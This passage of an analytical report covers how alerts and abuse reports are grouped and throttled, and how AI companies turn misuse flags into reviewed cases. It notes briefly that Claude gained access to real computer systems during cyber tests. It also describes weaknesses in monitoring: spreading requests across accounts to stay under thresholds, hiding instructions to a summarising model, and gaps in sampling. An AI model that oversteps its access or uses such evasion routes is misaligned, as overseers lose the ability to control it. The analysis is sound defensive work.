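The data have other limits. Only one dataset includes real everyday activity, from 44 servers at a business software company, and the researchers staged the attack there too. The rest come from test networks with simulated users. Four datasets cover less than two hours, and in one of these 98% of the alerts are true, a far higher share than in a real queue. These four don't explain the good result, since the mean rose to 0.99 without them. The longest dataset covers 27 days, so none could show how well the method works against an intruder who waits for months.

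Uetz and colleagues also assume that every alert takes equally long to review. This probably understates how many alerts a team could review when many of the top ones belong to one attack. An analyst who has understood the first few should get through the rest quickly, whereas 43 unrelated alerts would need 43 separate investigations.

### What a throttle takes away

Uetz and colleagues didn't test throttling, but their results suggest two ways in which it could make real attacks harder to see.

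First, repeated alerts are themselves evidence. Accumulation, which only counts alerts, outperformed the severity ratings that experts had written. If a throttle passes one alert an hour for each combination of rule and account and drops the rest without counting them, a burst of a thousand alerts looks the same as a single alert. Reviewers would still see which different rules an account had triggered, because the first alert from each rule gets through. They would lose that information too if the throttle passed one alert an hour per account, regardless of the rule.

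A counter helps but may not be enough. Accumulation worked best with a one-minute window, and its mean AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with a one-hour window. A count such as "1,000 repeats in the past hour" doesn't show whether the repeats came in one burst or at a steady rate. The compressed timestamps that Tedesco and Aickelin proposed would preserve that timing. It is probably simplest to calculate the scores first and throttle afterwards. This should be fast enough, since the combined method handled 413 alerts a second on one desktop computer, or nearly 36 million a day.

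*CT0* (2026), which presents an AI model for security work, offers some further evidence that alert counts matter. It includes a test on 1.59 million alerts from a public dataset that Uetz and colleagues also used. The researchers grouped the alerts by machine, rule and five-minute period, then used each method to select about a quarter of the 47,064 groups for review. Ranking groups by their number of alerts kept 42.4% of those that belonged to an attack. The model kept 6.0%, while a random selection would have kept about 26%.

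Counting looks much less effective here than in the results of Uetz and colleagues, probably in part because the unit of measurement differs. A burst of a thousand true alerts counts a thousand times in a ranking of alerts, but only once or twice in a ranking of groups.

The second concern is timing, because the combined score reached its mean AUROC of 0.92 by using alerts from both before and after the one it was scoring. With only earlier alerts, the mean dropped to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. AUROC hardly changed on three datasets, but it fell from 1.00 to 0.60 on the 27-day one.

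In the eight-alert example, a ranking made after a half-hour wait can move both payroll-server alerts to the top, but one made at 9:04 can't take the 9:20 download into account. A live throttle has the same limitation as the 9:04 ranking because it holds back or passes each alert immediately, before the later alerts that would show its importance arrive.

Uetz and colleagues point out that many teams run their risk rules only once an hour or once a day, so a delay of 30 minutes may be acceptable. Where it isn't, a throttle could decide immediately which alerts to release, but store the rest and release any whose score rises after later events, though none of the tests described here tried this.

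A deliberate flood of alerts against one machine would push that machine's alerts up the ranking and all others down, because accumulation counts the repeated alerts that a throttle would suppress as evidence of danger. Looking for variety in the alerts is only a partial defence, because a program like Stick could set off many different rules. Uetz and colleagues argue that such diversions work just as well against teams that don't use risk scores. They also expect some attackers to leave long gaps between steps so that no time window contains more than one. But a single step often sets off several rules at once, which would make this evasion harder.

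### Tests that count missed attacks

Few researchers have measured what a filter misses in real use. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI methods for screening alerts and found only nine with evidence from real SOC data or working deployments. One of the nine is the Illinois study, which measured alerts but didn't test a filter. Four others are by members of the survey team. Only one of the 87 studies tested a method in more than one environment, and few tested one against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

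The survey also found very few studies with negative results, which makes the published figures look better than they should. The strongest results are still impressive. DeepCASE, which lets analysts judge groups of similar event sequences at once, reduced their workload by about 90% and underestimated the risk in less than 0.001% of cases. Some of the researchers behind the survey had built a screening system that caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts at one organisation. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a filter shortens the queue at a fixed miss rate, such as 2%, because a filter can otherwise look good just by discarding more alerts.

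*Carbon Filter* (Oliver, Batta and colleagues, 2024) reports an industrial test in enough detail to apply that standard. The system handles alerts about programs on customers' computers by comparing the command that started a program with some 16,000 clusters of similar commands from past alerts. If the command fits a cluster, the system checks 28 other features, such as the program's reputation and whether it gained extra privileges. It dismisses the alert only if all of these look normal for that cluster. Alerts that don't fit any cluster get a score based largely on how rare they are.

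The researchers tested it on two sets of alerts that security experts had labelled:

| Experts who labelled the alerts | Malicious alerts kept | Malicious alerts lost | False alerts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team that writes the detection rules | 108 | 0 | 82.5% |
| The team that handles customers' alerts | 945 | 58 | 84% |

The first result meets the 2% standard, but the second doesn't because the filter lost nearly 6% of the malicious alerts. However, the filter raised the share of malicious alerts in the second team's queue from 1.2% to 6.8%.

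Both results are less certain than they look because they rest on few distinct malicious alerts. The alerts that experts labelled included a larger share of malicious ones than occurs in practice, so the researchers copied some alerts to restore realistic proportions. The 108 malicious alerts in the first set are copies of only 32, and the 1,003 in the second are copies of 88. A filter that misses 9% of malicious alerts would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 32. The 58 lost alerts may be copies of just a few, and it is unclear whether those came from one attack or several.

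The paper's introduction gives a much lower figure for the share of malicious alerts that the filter misclassifies, "0.1% or less". This doesn't match the second test, but it is close to the share of removed alerts that were malicious (58 of 68,381). When attacks are rare, that share is small even for a bad filter. If a filter had removed 84% of the alerts in the second set at random, only 1.2% of the removed alerts would have been malicious, but the team would have lost 84% of its malicious alerts.

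Carbon Filter can recover from some mistakes because it stops using a cluster to dismiss alerts once someone finds a malicious alert in it. Handwritten exceptions in detection rules may last much longer. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions meant to silence false alarms accumulate in collections of rules and stay there. A suppression window ends after a few hours, but these exceptions can keep hiding alerts long after people have forgotten why they were added.

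Some newer systems use AI agents to investigate each alert before a person sees it. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), such an agent caught about 97% of 475 true alerts, missing 14, and correctly rejected 73.4% of the false ones. The paper estimates that experienced analysts working under time pressure catch 85% to 90% of true alerts and reject 70% to 80% of false ones. The agent's results varied by type of attack. It caught 99.3% of password-guessing attacks but rejected only 61% of the false alarms about them. For faulty security settings, it caught 94% of the true cases and rejected 82.7% of the false alarms.

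About 60% of the alerts in that test were true, a far higher share than in a real queue. At the Illinois centre, a filter that removed 73.4% of the alerts left for human review would still leave nearly 3,700 a day, more than four times as many as the analysts had time for. To cut the queue to a number they could review, the agent would have to reject about 94% of those alerts, and being that strict might well make it miss more true ones.

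Grouping alerts avoids this trade-off because it doesn't remove any, but it can mix unrelated events. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) compared grouping alerts by time alone with grouping them by both time and the links between them. The groups based on time alone often contained more noise and combined more different attacks. An analyst who finds the first attack in such a group might close the case and overlook the second. However, the difference was small and the experiment was an initial one. None of the 30 studies on linking alerts in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues had tested its method on real SOC data or in a deployment.

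The *CT0* test comes closest to counting attacks instead of alerts, because it also recorded how many of 48 attack stages each of two comparison models covered. An earlier, smaller version of the CT0 model kept only 7.8% of the groups that belonged to an attack, but those groups covered 30 of the 48 stages. Qwen, a general-purpose language model, kept 5.7% of the groups and covered 21 stages. Both models failed badly by the usual measure, but an analyst would still have seen at least one sign of about half the stages. If the full logs were still available, those signs might have been enough to find the rest.

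## What happened when child-abuse reports were bundled?

The tests in the last section all used alerts about computers. Reports about what people post and say online are closer to AI misuse flags. The CyberTipline, a large system that collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation and passes them to police, has let companies merge reports since March 2024.

### The CyberTipline and bundling

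The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, set up the CyberTipline in 1998. US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline once they know about it. Since 2024, platforms have also had to report child sex trafficking and attempts to entice children online. But according to *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), by an NCMEC vice president, the law doesn't require platforms to look for such material or send detailed reports.

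NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for that year. NCMEC escalated just over 53,000 of them, or about one in 400, because they were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for police to consider investigating, and "informational" if it doesn't. A report also counts as informational if it contains a widely shared image that people seem to have posted without malice. Police can set informational reports aside, and according to NCMEC's *Briefly*, some agencies have chosen not to receive them. In 2023 about 18 million reports, half the total, were informational.

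Memes made up an unknown but significant share of the reports. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people at platforms, NCMEC, police agencies and civil society groups to describe a detective's typical morning. Three of the detective's eight new reports concern the same meme, an illegal picture of a child that people share as a joke. The police know the picture well, and the child in it doesn't need rescuing. Closing the three reports takes 15 minutes, and the office gets hundreds like them every year.

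If 10,000 people share a meme, bundling lets a large platform send one report, or a few, instead of 10,000. According to *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), by NCMEC's chief legal officer, bundled reports still contain information on every user and incident. Bundling is therefore more like grouping alerts into a case than suppressing repeats. When Souras testified in March 2025, Meta was the only company bundling reports.

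### NCMEC's totals

| Year | Reports | Incidents | Informational reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 36.2 million | 18 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 29.2 million | 4.6 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | None given | 4.5 million |

The 2024 incident total is NCMEC's estimate of how many reports there would have been without bundling. For 2023, NCMEC treats each report as one incident.

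Reports fell by 15.7 million in 2024. Bundling accounts for 8.7 million of the drop, the difference between that year's incidents and reports. The other 7 million came from platforms reporting fewer incidents.

Nearly all the bundled reports seem to have been informational. NCMEC estimates that without bundling, informational reports would have made up 46% of all incidents in 2024, or about 13.4 million. The actual figure was 4.6 million, and the difference is almost exactly the number of reports that bundling removed. This fits NCMEC's description of bundling as a measure for certain informational reports, though it can't show that NCMEC and Meta judged every one correctly.

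The 2025 figures are harder to interpret. Without an incident total, outsiders can't tell whether the small rise in reports came from more incidents or less bundling. NCMEC also counts 18.8 million referrals for that year. Adding the informational reports gives 23.3 million, which is 2 million more than the total number of reports. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference.

### Fewer reports and less abuse

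*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of CyberTipline statistics, distinguishes between illegal, detected, reported and uniquely actionable incidents. A change at any of these stages can reduce the number of reports. Bundling changes only how companies report the incidents they have detected.

The other 7 million probably disappeared at the detection stage. Between December 2023 and the summer of 2024, Meta made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger, which prevents the company from reading or scanning messages. Even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling, Facebook reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents than the year before. Souras calls encryption the most probable cause. Meta had also stopped reporting some images that didn't meet the legal definition of abuse material, but this removed at most 200,000 reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss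 also each reported at least 20% less, for no clear reason.

Souras concludes that the fall doesn't mean fewer crimes. That is plausible, but the reports alone can't confirm it or rule it out. NCMEC warns on its *Data Insights* page that the reports don't measure how common a crime is.

A clearer example comes from the European Union, where a legal change in December 2020 stopped platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. Reports for EU countries fell by about 58% until a temporary exemption allowed scanning again, as NCMEC notes in *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse itself is unlikely to have fallen that much and then recovered as soon as scanning resumed. The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, so the total for 2026 may fall for the same reason.

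Reports can also rise without any increase in abuse. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting it was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year it was compulsory.

### Reports from AI companies

In 2025, Amazon sent the CyberTipline 1,098,047 reports from its scans of public web data, which it checks for known abuse material before training AI models. Amazon (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers had found 99.6% of them to be false positives. Amazon retracted all but the 4,376 correct reports. Without the retracted reports, the CyberTipline's total for 2025 would be about 20.2 million, slightly below the year before.

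A precision of 0.4% is less than half that of the hypothetical detector in the first section. NCMEC could do little with the reports because none identified a suspect or a location. Bundling them would have shortened the queue but left the 4,376 real cases just as hard to find. Amazon now has people check these detections before it reports them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

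OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, covering 74,559 pieces of content. Although the two totals are close, each report does not necessarily concern one item from one user. OpenAI explains that the same user or item can lead to several reports, and that one report can include several items. It also sends supplementary reports about the worst cases, such as ongoing abuse, and counts these in the total. We therefore can't tell from either figure how many users OpenAI reported or how many children were involved.

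xAI, which makes the Grok models, sent over 135,000 reports in 2025. At first, police could not act on more than 90% of them because they contained so little about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). After NCMEC complained to xAI's sister company X Corp., xAI sent all its past reports again with more detail.

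NCMEC received about 400,000 reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI, not counting Amazon's. About a third of them contained too little information to tell how anyone had used the AI, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026).

### Telling urgent reports from the rest

Even without the memes, police struggle to tell which reports matter. The detective described by Grossman and colleagues has two reports, each about a single, decades-old image. Reports like these rarely lead to anything further, but occasionally the person who uploaded the image is abusing a child. The reports often lack helpful details such as the uploader's internet address. The researchers suggested that NCMEC check whether an address had also been used to share abuse material on file-sharing networks, which would be much like risk-based alerting.

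Another report contains a new video of a young child. After half an hour's work, the detective notices that the username differs by one digit from a name in an earlier report from another platform. The office has already passed on that earlier report. At the time, NCMEC had begun to link reports that shared certain identifiers, but not every police agency's software displayed the links.

Legal limits can cause further delay. If nobody at the platform has opened a file, NCMEC can't open it either, and police in some places get a search warrant to be safe. After all this, the detective may find that the file is the familiar meme. Techdirt cites estimates from the researchers' full study that between 5% and 7.6% of US reports lead to an arrest.

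Missing information has since become more common. From 2021 to 2023, about 4% of reports had too little information for NCMEC to tell which police force should receive them. The share of companies' reports with this problem was over 8% in 2024 and over 10% in 2025, although Amazon sent about half of the reports affected in 2025. According to The Washington Times (2026), police closed 28% of Facebook's reports and 36% of Instagram's for lack of information, though these percentages apparently cover only reports about enticement and trafficking. In August 2026 NCMEC told the Senate committee that all eight companies it had criticised, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, had significantly improved their reporting.

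Companies have also had trouble with repeated reports about conversations. In mid-2025 Meta expanded its scanning of Instagram and flooded NCMEC and the police with near-duplicates. Meta (2026) says it has since fixed the problem. Discord sometimes reported the same conversation more than once, and now combines its reports into 12-hour batches (Discord, 2026). This is somewhat like a suppression window, but it delays reports instead of discarding repeats. A child in immediate danger can't wait 12 hours, so such a system needs a way for urgent reports to skip the batch.

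Meta's letter also describes two faults in how software combined or sorted reports. In the first, Meta's system for bundling several media files included violent images unrelated to child exploitation. In the second, NCMEC had agreed to treat some lower-priority reports of sexual conversations as informational, but a coding error sent them to the police units that investigate crimes against children. When NCMEC corrected the error, the number of reports reaching those units about matters other than abuse images fell by about 45%. The error wasted police time, but marking an urgent report as informational could have been worse, because the report might never reach an agency that has opted out of receiving informational reports.

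### Images and conversations

Bundling works for memes because software can recognise copies of an image. NCMEC's staff view and label a file, and the software stores its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. When another company reports the same file, the software recognises it and staff don't have to view it again. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique.

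This leaves staff more time for new material. As with the bitcoin-mining alert at the Illinois centre, one new report can be more useful than thousands of repeats. In February 2026, for example, NCMEC received a report with apparently new images of an infant. Shehan says that staff used data in the files to find a likely address in Louisiana, and that police arrested a suspect within five hours of the referral.

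Small changes to a meme can prevent image-matching software from recognising it. Amazon produced more than a million false positives while looking for matches to known material, and it hasn't explained what went wrong.

Conversations are much harder to match. Two people who ask an AI model for the same harmful thing will rarely use the same words, so exact matching would merge very few of their flags. Looser matching would merge more, but some of the merged flags would differ in ways that matter.

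Even an exact match doesn't always make a report redundant. Grossman and colleagues describe gangs that trick children into sending nude pictures and then demand money. The gangs use each email address and phone number only once but repeat whole sentences across chats. Matching those sentences could link many reports to one gang and send them all to the same police agency. But each chat has a different victim who needs help, so police would need to read every report, which they don't need to do for copies of a meme.

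Police can apply what they know about the child in a meme to every copy, but they still know little about the people who sent it. An adult who sends the meme to a child may deserve investigation, but a bundled report lists that adult among everyone else who shared it, so they may go unnoticed unless someone reads the list closely.

An AI misuse campaign also differs from a viral meme in that it may consist of many different conversations from one group, rather than one item shared by many unrelated people. A system that merges flags by content would handle the meme well but could easily miss the campaign.

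Nobody appears to have published a count of victims or offenders that police have missed because of bundling. Coffren (2025), testifying for NCMEC, calls bundling "beneficial", and Meta says it made reports easier for police to manage and prioritise. Neither gives figures for the time saved or the outcomes of bundled cases.

Comparing arrests before and after bundling wouldn't isolate its effect, because Meta was introducing encryption at around the same time and Congress expanded the reporting duty two months after bundling began. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* reports that referrals about abuse material fell by about 24% between the first and second halves of 2024. NCMEC offers no definitive explanation. Bundling is unlikely to explain much of the drop, since it mostly affected informational reports rather than referrals.

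A better test would be to take a random sample of the users listed in bundled reports and check how many had abused or approached a child. NCMEC could probably draw one, since bundled reports still list every user, but police would have to spend time finding out what those users had done.

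## How do AI companies turn flags into cases for review?

Conversations are harder to match than memes, so AI companies mostly group their flags by account, and reviewers judge a user's behaviour rather than a single message. If somebody asks ChatGPT for code to break into a particular company's server, several automated systems handle the request before a person sees it, if anyone ever does.

### From a message to a flag

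OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. A fast classifier scans every message for its topic. It can label a request as related to hacking, for example, but it doesn't assess whether the request is harmful. A slower reasoning model then checks which category of threat the reply falls into, if any, and blocks the reply if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that track patterns of activity inside the model as it writes. If a pattern looks dangerous, the system pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

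Running a fast classifier before a reasoning model saves computing time, and the two stages together can remove many false flags. The invented company from the first section has 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. If the fast classifier passes on 98% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the rest, the reasoning model has to read about a million conversations. If the reasoning model then flags 95% of the harmful ones it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the company ends up with 931 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Reviewing them would take about 114 people, compared with 1,050 for the single detector in the earlier example.

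The 20 harmful conversations that the fast classifier misses never reach the reasoning model, so improving that model wouldn't catch them. The calculation also underestimates false flags, because the harmless conversations that reach the reasoning model are the ones that most resemble misuse, such as a security professional's request for exploit code. OpenAI tested its monitor on deliberately difficult examples, so the results don't measure what share of its flags in actual use are correct.

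Anthropic's classifiers can also affect a reply immediately. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the system can add instructions that steer Claude away from writing spam or malware, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop Claude from answering at all. Software may therefore have prevented the immediate harm before a reviewer reads the flag, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the user is likely to try again.

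### From flags to an account

One flag is weak evidence about a user, so companies add up each user's flags. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic explain that a common measure is the violation rate, the share of a user's exchanges that classifiers flag.

A threshold on users' flag rate can select different people than a threshold on their number of flags. Suppose classifiers flag 4 of one user's 20 messages and 50 of another user's 5,000. A 5% threshold would select only the first user, whose rate is 20%, while a threshold of 25 flags would select only the second, whose rate is 1%. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the second user would get about five false flags. The other 45 might come from a busy security firm or from an attacker who hides harmful requests among routine ones.

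OpenAI's thresholds for escalating an account vary between products, and the company doesn't publish them. OpenAI says accounts that reach them "may be escalated for deeper automated review and, in certain cases, manual review". For cyber misuse, the signs include repeated attempts to chain exploits together, so someone who asks once for code to break into a server might not be escalated.

A threshold like this works much like the Suricata rule that requires ten emails in a minute. Nothing reaches the next stage until the threshold is met. Somebody who spreads 50 flagged requests over ten accounts could stay below it, with only five on each. OpenAI notes that a user can combine individually allowed steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools" into something harmful.

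When an account crosses a threshold, OpenAI can send it for review, monitor it more closely, make the model refuse more of its requests, invite the user to apply for a programme for vetted researchers, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for users it considers high-risk.

Identifying who is responsible is harder when an account belongs to a business that has built its own product on OpenAI's models, because thousands of people may send messages through that account. The business can attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each user's messages, which lets OpenAI block one person without cutting off everybody else. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells businesses to make sure that blocked users can't open a new account, and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. If the business doesn't send identifiers, OpenAI can't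 easily tell one persistent attacker from fifty people who each set off a single false alarm.

### The reviewer's decision

OpenAI described its human review in April 2026, mainly in connection with violence. Reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can also lower a flag's priority instead of dismissing or escalating it. After a ban, OpenAI tries to close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones, though users can appeal.

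If a case suggests serious real-world harm, a smaller group investigates it further using structured risk criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time.

This account implies that a person assesses every flagged conversation or account, while the system card provides for manual review only "in certain cases". Both may be accurate, since the system card covers biological, chemical and cyber misuse.

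Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how many flags its staff read. Their published figures mostly count actions. In the data accompanying OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, each action on a piece of content counts separately, and a warning to a user counts as a suspension.

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). At five minutes per account, reviewing them would have taken about 80 people, and reviewing the next half-year's bans would have taken about 650. Unless Anthropic expanded its review staff just as quickly, software probably decided most of the later bans.

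Appeals provide some check on mistaken bans. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. This low rate is only weak evidence that mistaken bans are rare, because fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, and some people with a good case may not have bothered. Appeals also can't reveal misuse that nobody flagged.

Reviewers rely mainly on automated flags to find misuse. For business customers of its most capable models, Anthropic by default lets no employee read stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can get access in circumstances such as an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These limits protect customers' privacy, but reviewers can't browse the records on a hunch as SOC analysts can, so anything the automated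 systems miss will probably stay unread.

### Summaries of summaries

Adding up flags doesn't help if no single message deserves one. This became a practical problem for Anthropic in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. A classifier that judges each click separately has no reason to flag any of them, so the violation rate stays at zero however many clicks there are.

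Sumers and colleagues addressed this with hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and then a model summarizes those summaries. Suppose an account has had 300 interactions with Claude. Each can include screenshots and run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the words or parts of words that a model processes). The model reduces each interaction to a few hundred tokens in a fixed format that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used.

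At 300 tokens each, the 300 summaries come to 90,000 tokens, which a model can read at once. It then writes a report on the whole account that breaks down the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions as evidence. For a click farm, the report might describe 280 requests to open adverts and click on them. Each request is unremarkable by itself, but all 280 together are hard to explain as testing.

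The model's instructions also define several tiers of harm, with examples of each, and the model assigns the account to one. Anthropic uses the tier to decide which reports people should read. A reviewer starts with the report. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others, then decides whether to warn or ban the user.

The model can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, because it is instructed to report anything clearly harmful. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which weren't mentioned in its instructions. Excluding activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

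The method usually covers one user at a time. If a click farm gave each of 500 accounts only a few clicks, the model would write 500 short reports, and each might look like honest testing.

### Clusters across accounts

Anthropic's other tool, Clio, can group conversations from different accounts (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model writes a short description of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. Software turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar meanings close together, and groups nearby embeddings into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and summary and arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings that analysts can explore on a map.

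For general research, Clio discards clusters that come from only a few accounts, to protect privacy. For safety work it keeps them, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. Anthropic used this to find a network of accounts producing keywords to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Staff investigate a suspicious cluster before banning anyone, because it can include innocent users.

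The methods differ mainly in what they can join together:

| Method | What it joins | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for single exchanges | Nothing | A request that is harmful in itself | Harm that comes from repetition |
| Violation rate | Flags on one account | A user who keeps making flagged requests | Harm that classifiers don't flag |
| Hierarchical summarization | One user's interactions | A click farm on one account | A click farm spread over many accounts |
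| Clio | Similar conversations on many accounts | Many accounts doing the same thing | One serious case, or accounts doing different jobs for one group |

Clustering conversations by content can separate members of the same group, as bundling reports by content can. If one member uses Claude to write scam emails and another uses it to repair malware, their conversations will probably land in different clusters, along with those of people who have nothing to do with the group. Anthropic also has investigators who look for connections by comparing an account's activity with normal use, checking it against outside reports and watching forums where criminals meet. Their work led to the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and Anthropic disrupted those cases between December 2025 and August 2026.

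Clio can also shorten the queue by showing why classifiers raise false flags. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score conversations for how concerning they were, then compared the average score in each cluster with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation between the two measures was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers looked for mistakes in the clusters where the measures disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so much personal information.

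Correcting a classifier prevents such flags, whereas a throttle would only hold some of them back. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 when it retrained a biology classifier to react to far fewer harmless requests.

The comparison also revealed likely misses. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. But the researchers treated the Claude model's scores as correct, so the comparison wouldn't have shown mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

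### What a summary can leave out

In these systems, unlike with a throttle, a model reads everything in scope and passes on a small part of each item, so a company has to leave less unread. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the model leaves out.

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team checked summaries of single interactions against the originals. Their sample included real use and internal tests in which staff tried to misuse the system. They rated accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale and found 96% of summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough, counting those with minor flaws as acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the summaries, and today's models probably do better.

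At those rates, an account with 300 interactions would have about 12 summaries with serious inaccuracies and 6 with serious gaps. These errors hardly matter for a click farm, because the other summaries all show the same behaviour, but a gap could hide an account's only harmful request. The risk of a serious gap may also be higher than 2% for such a request, since people who want dangerous help often disguise what they are asking for. A user might also hide instructions to the summarising model in a message. Anthropic keeps its exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder.

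The evidence on whole-account reports is weaker. Sumers and colleagues found them "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but gave no figures. They also compared the harm tiers with reviewers' judgements, but reviewers opened the original messages only if the report seemed to show a violation. They therefore had no reason to check the messages when a report wrongly made an account look harmless.

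Even an accurate summary loses details that could connect two accounts. For example, the extortion gangs in the last section reused sentences, but a summary would probably record an attempt at extortion without the exact words. Reviewers would need the original text to connect the cases.

How long a company keeps that text therefore matters. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for its most capable models, after which the company deletes conversations unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. One reason for storing them is to detect attacks in which somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The evidence of such an attack is the number of near-repeats, which a suppression window without a counter would hide. But 30 days may be too short for slower attacks. The intruder at the Illinois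 centre had scanned the network about a month before breaking in, so a similar limit could have erased the records of the scan before anyone knew they were important.

### What it costs and who checks it

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, the invented company would spend about $49,000 a day to run Clio on all 100 million of its conversations, far less than it would pay the 1,050 people needed to review its original detector's flags.

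Hierarchical summarization probably costs much more per interaction, because the model may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens and screenshots to write each summary, though Sumers and colleagues give no figure. Anthropic has described using hierarchical summarization alongside cheaper classifiers for particular risks, such as computer use and cyber activity. OpenAI's fast classifier similarly limits what the reasoning model has to read. Reading everything in detail is still too expensive or too slow for some traffic, so a cheaper system often selects what gets a detailed reading.

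Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons weren't working on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of flags, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Human reviewers therefore had no flags from these filters to check.

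After finding the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review what people had written in about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the exercises chosen at random. At five minutes each, one person could have read those 92 transcripts in less than eight hours. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

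Reading the flagged transcripts was a good use of staff time, but it showed only whether the model raised false alarms. To find out what the model missed, someone would have to read a sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

A model also can't flag a conversation it never receives. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems during cyber tests. Anthropic had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing files for an outside evaluator. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These incidents concerned Claude's own behaviour rather than misuse by customers, but a misuse monitor could fail in the same way.

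The random sample in Anthropic's procedure helps human reviewers because the model may cite messages that support its own conclusion. But a random sample can easily miss rare events. If 5 of an account's 500 messages are harmful, a sample of 20 has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. A reviewer can use such a sample to confirm that an account is a click farm, but not to rule out a single dangerous request.

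### Reviewers outside the company

Some business customers, such as banks and law firms, can't let an AI company's staff read their data. Anthropic and OpenAI are both developing systems that leave the review to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring that checks a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological or cyber weapons, and for signs of stolen passwords. The flags go directly to the customer's reviewers. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026.

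OpenAI's version is called Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against an account. OpenAI hadn't published the technical details when it previewed the system in August 2026. As The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out, this meant outsiders couldn't check whether the system could trace patterns across conversations without OpenAI staff reading them.

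Customers may well be better than AI companies at judging whether correctly flagged activity is harmless. A bank can find out whether the employee who asked for exploit code works on its security team, which an AI company usually can't. But if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, its reviewers have little reason to report it.

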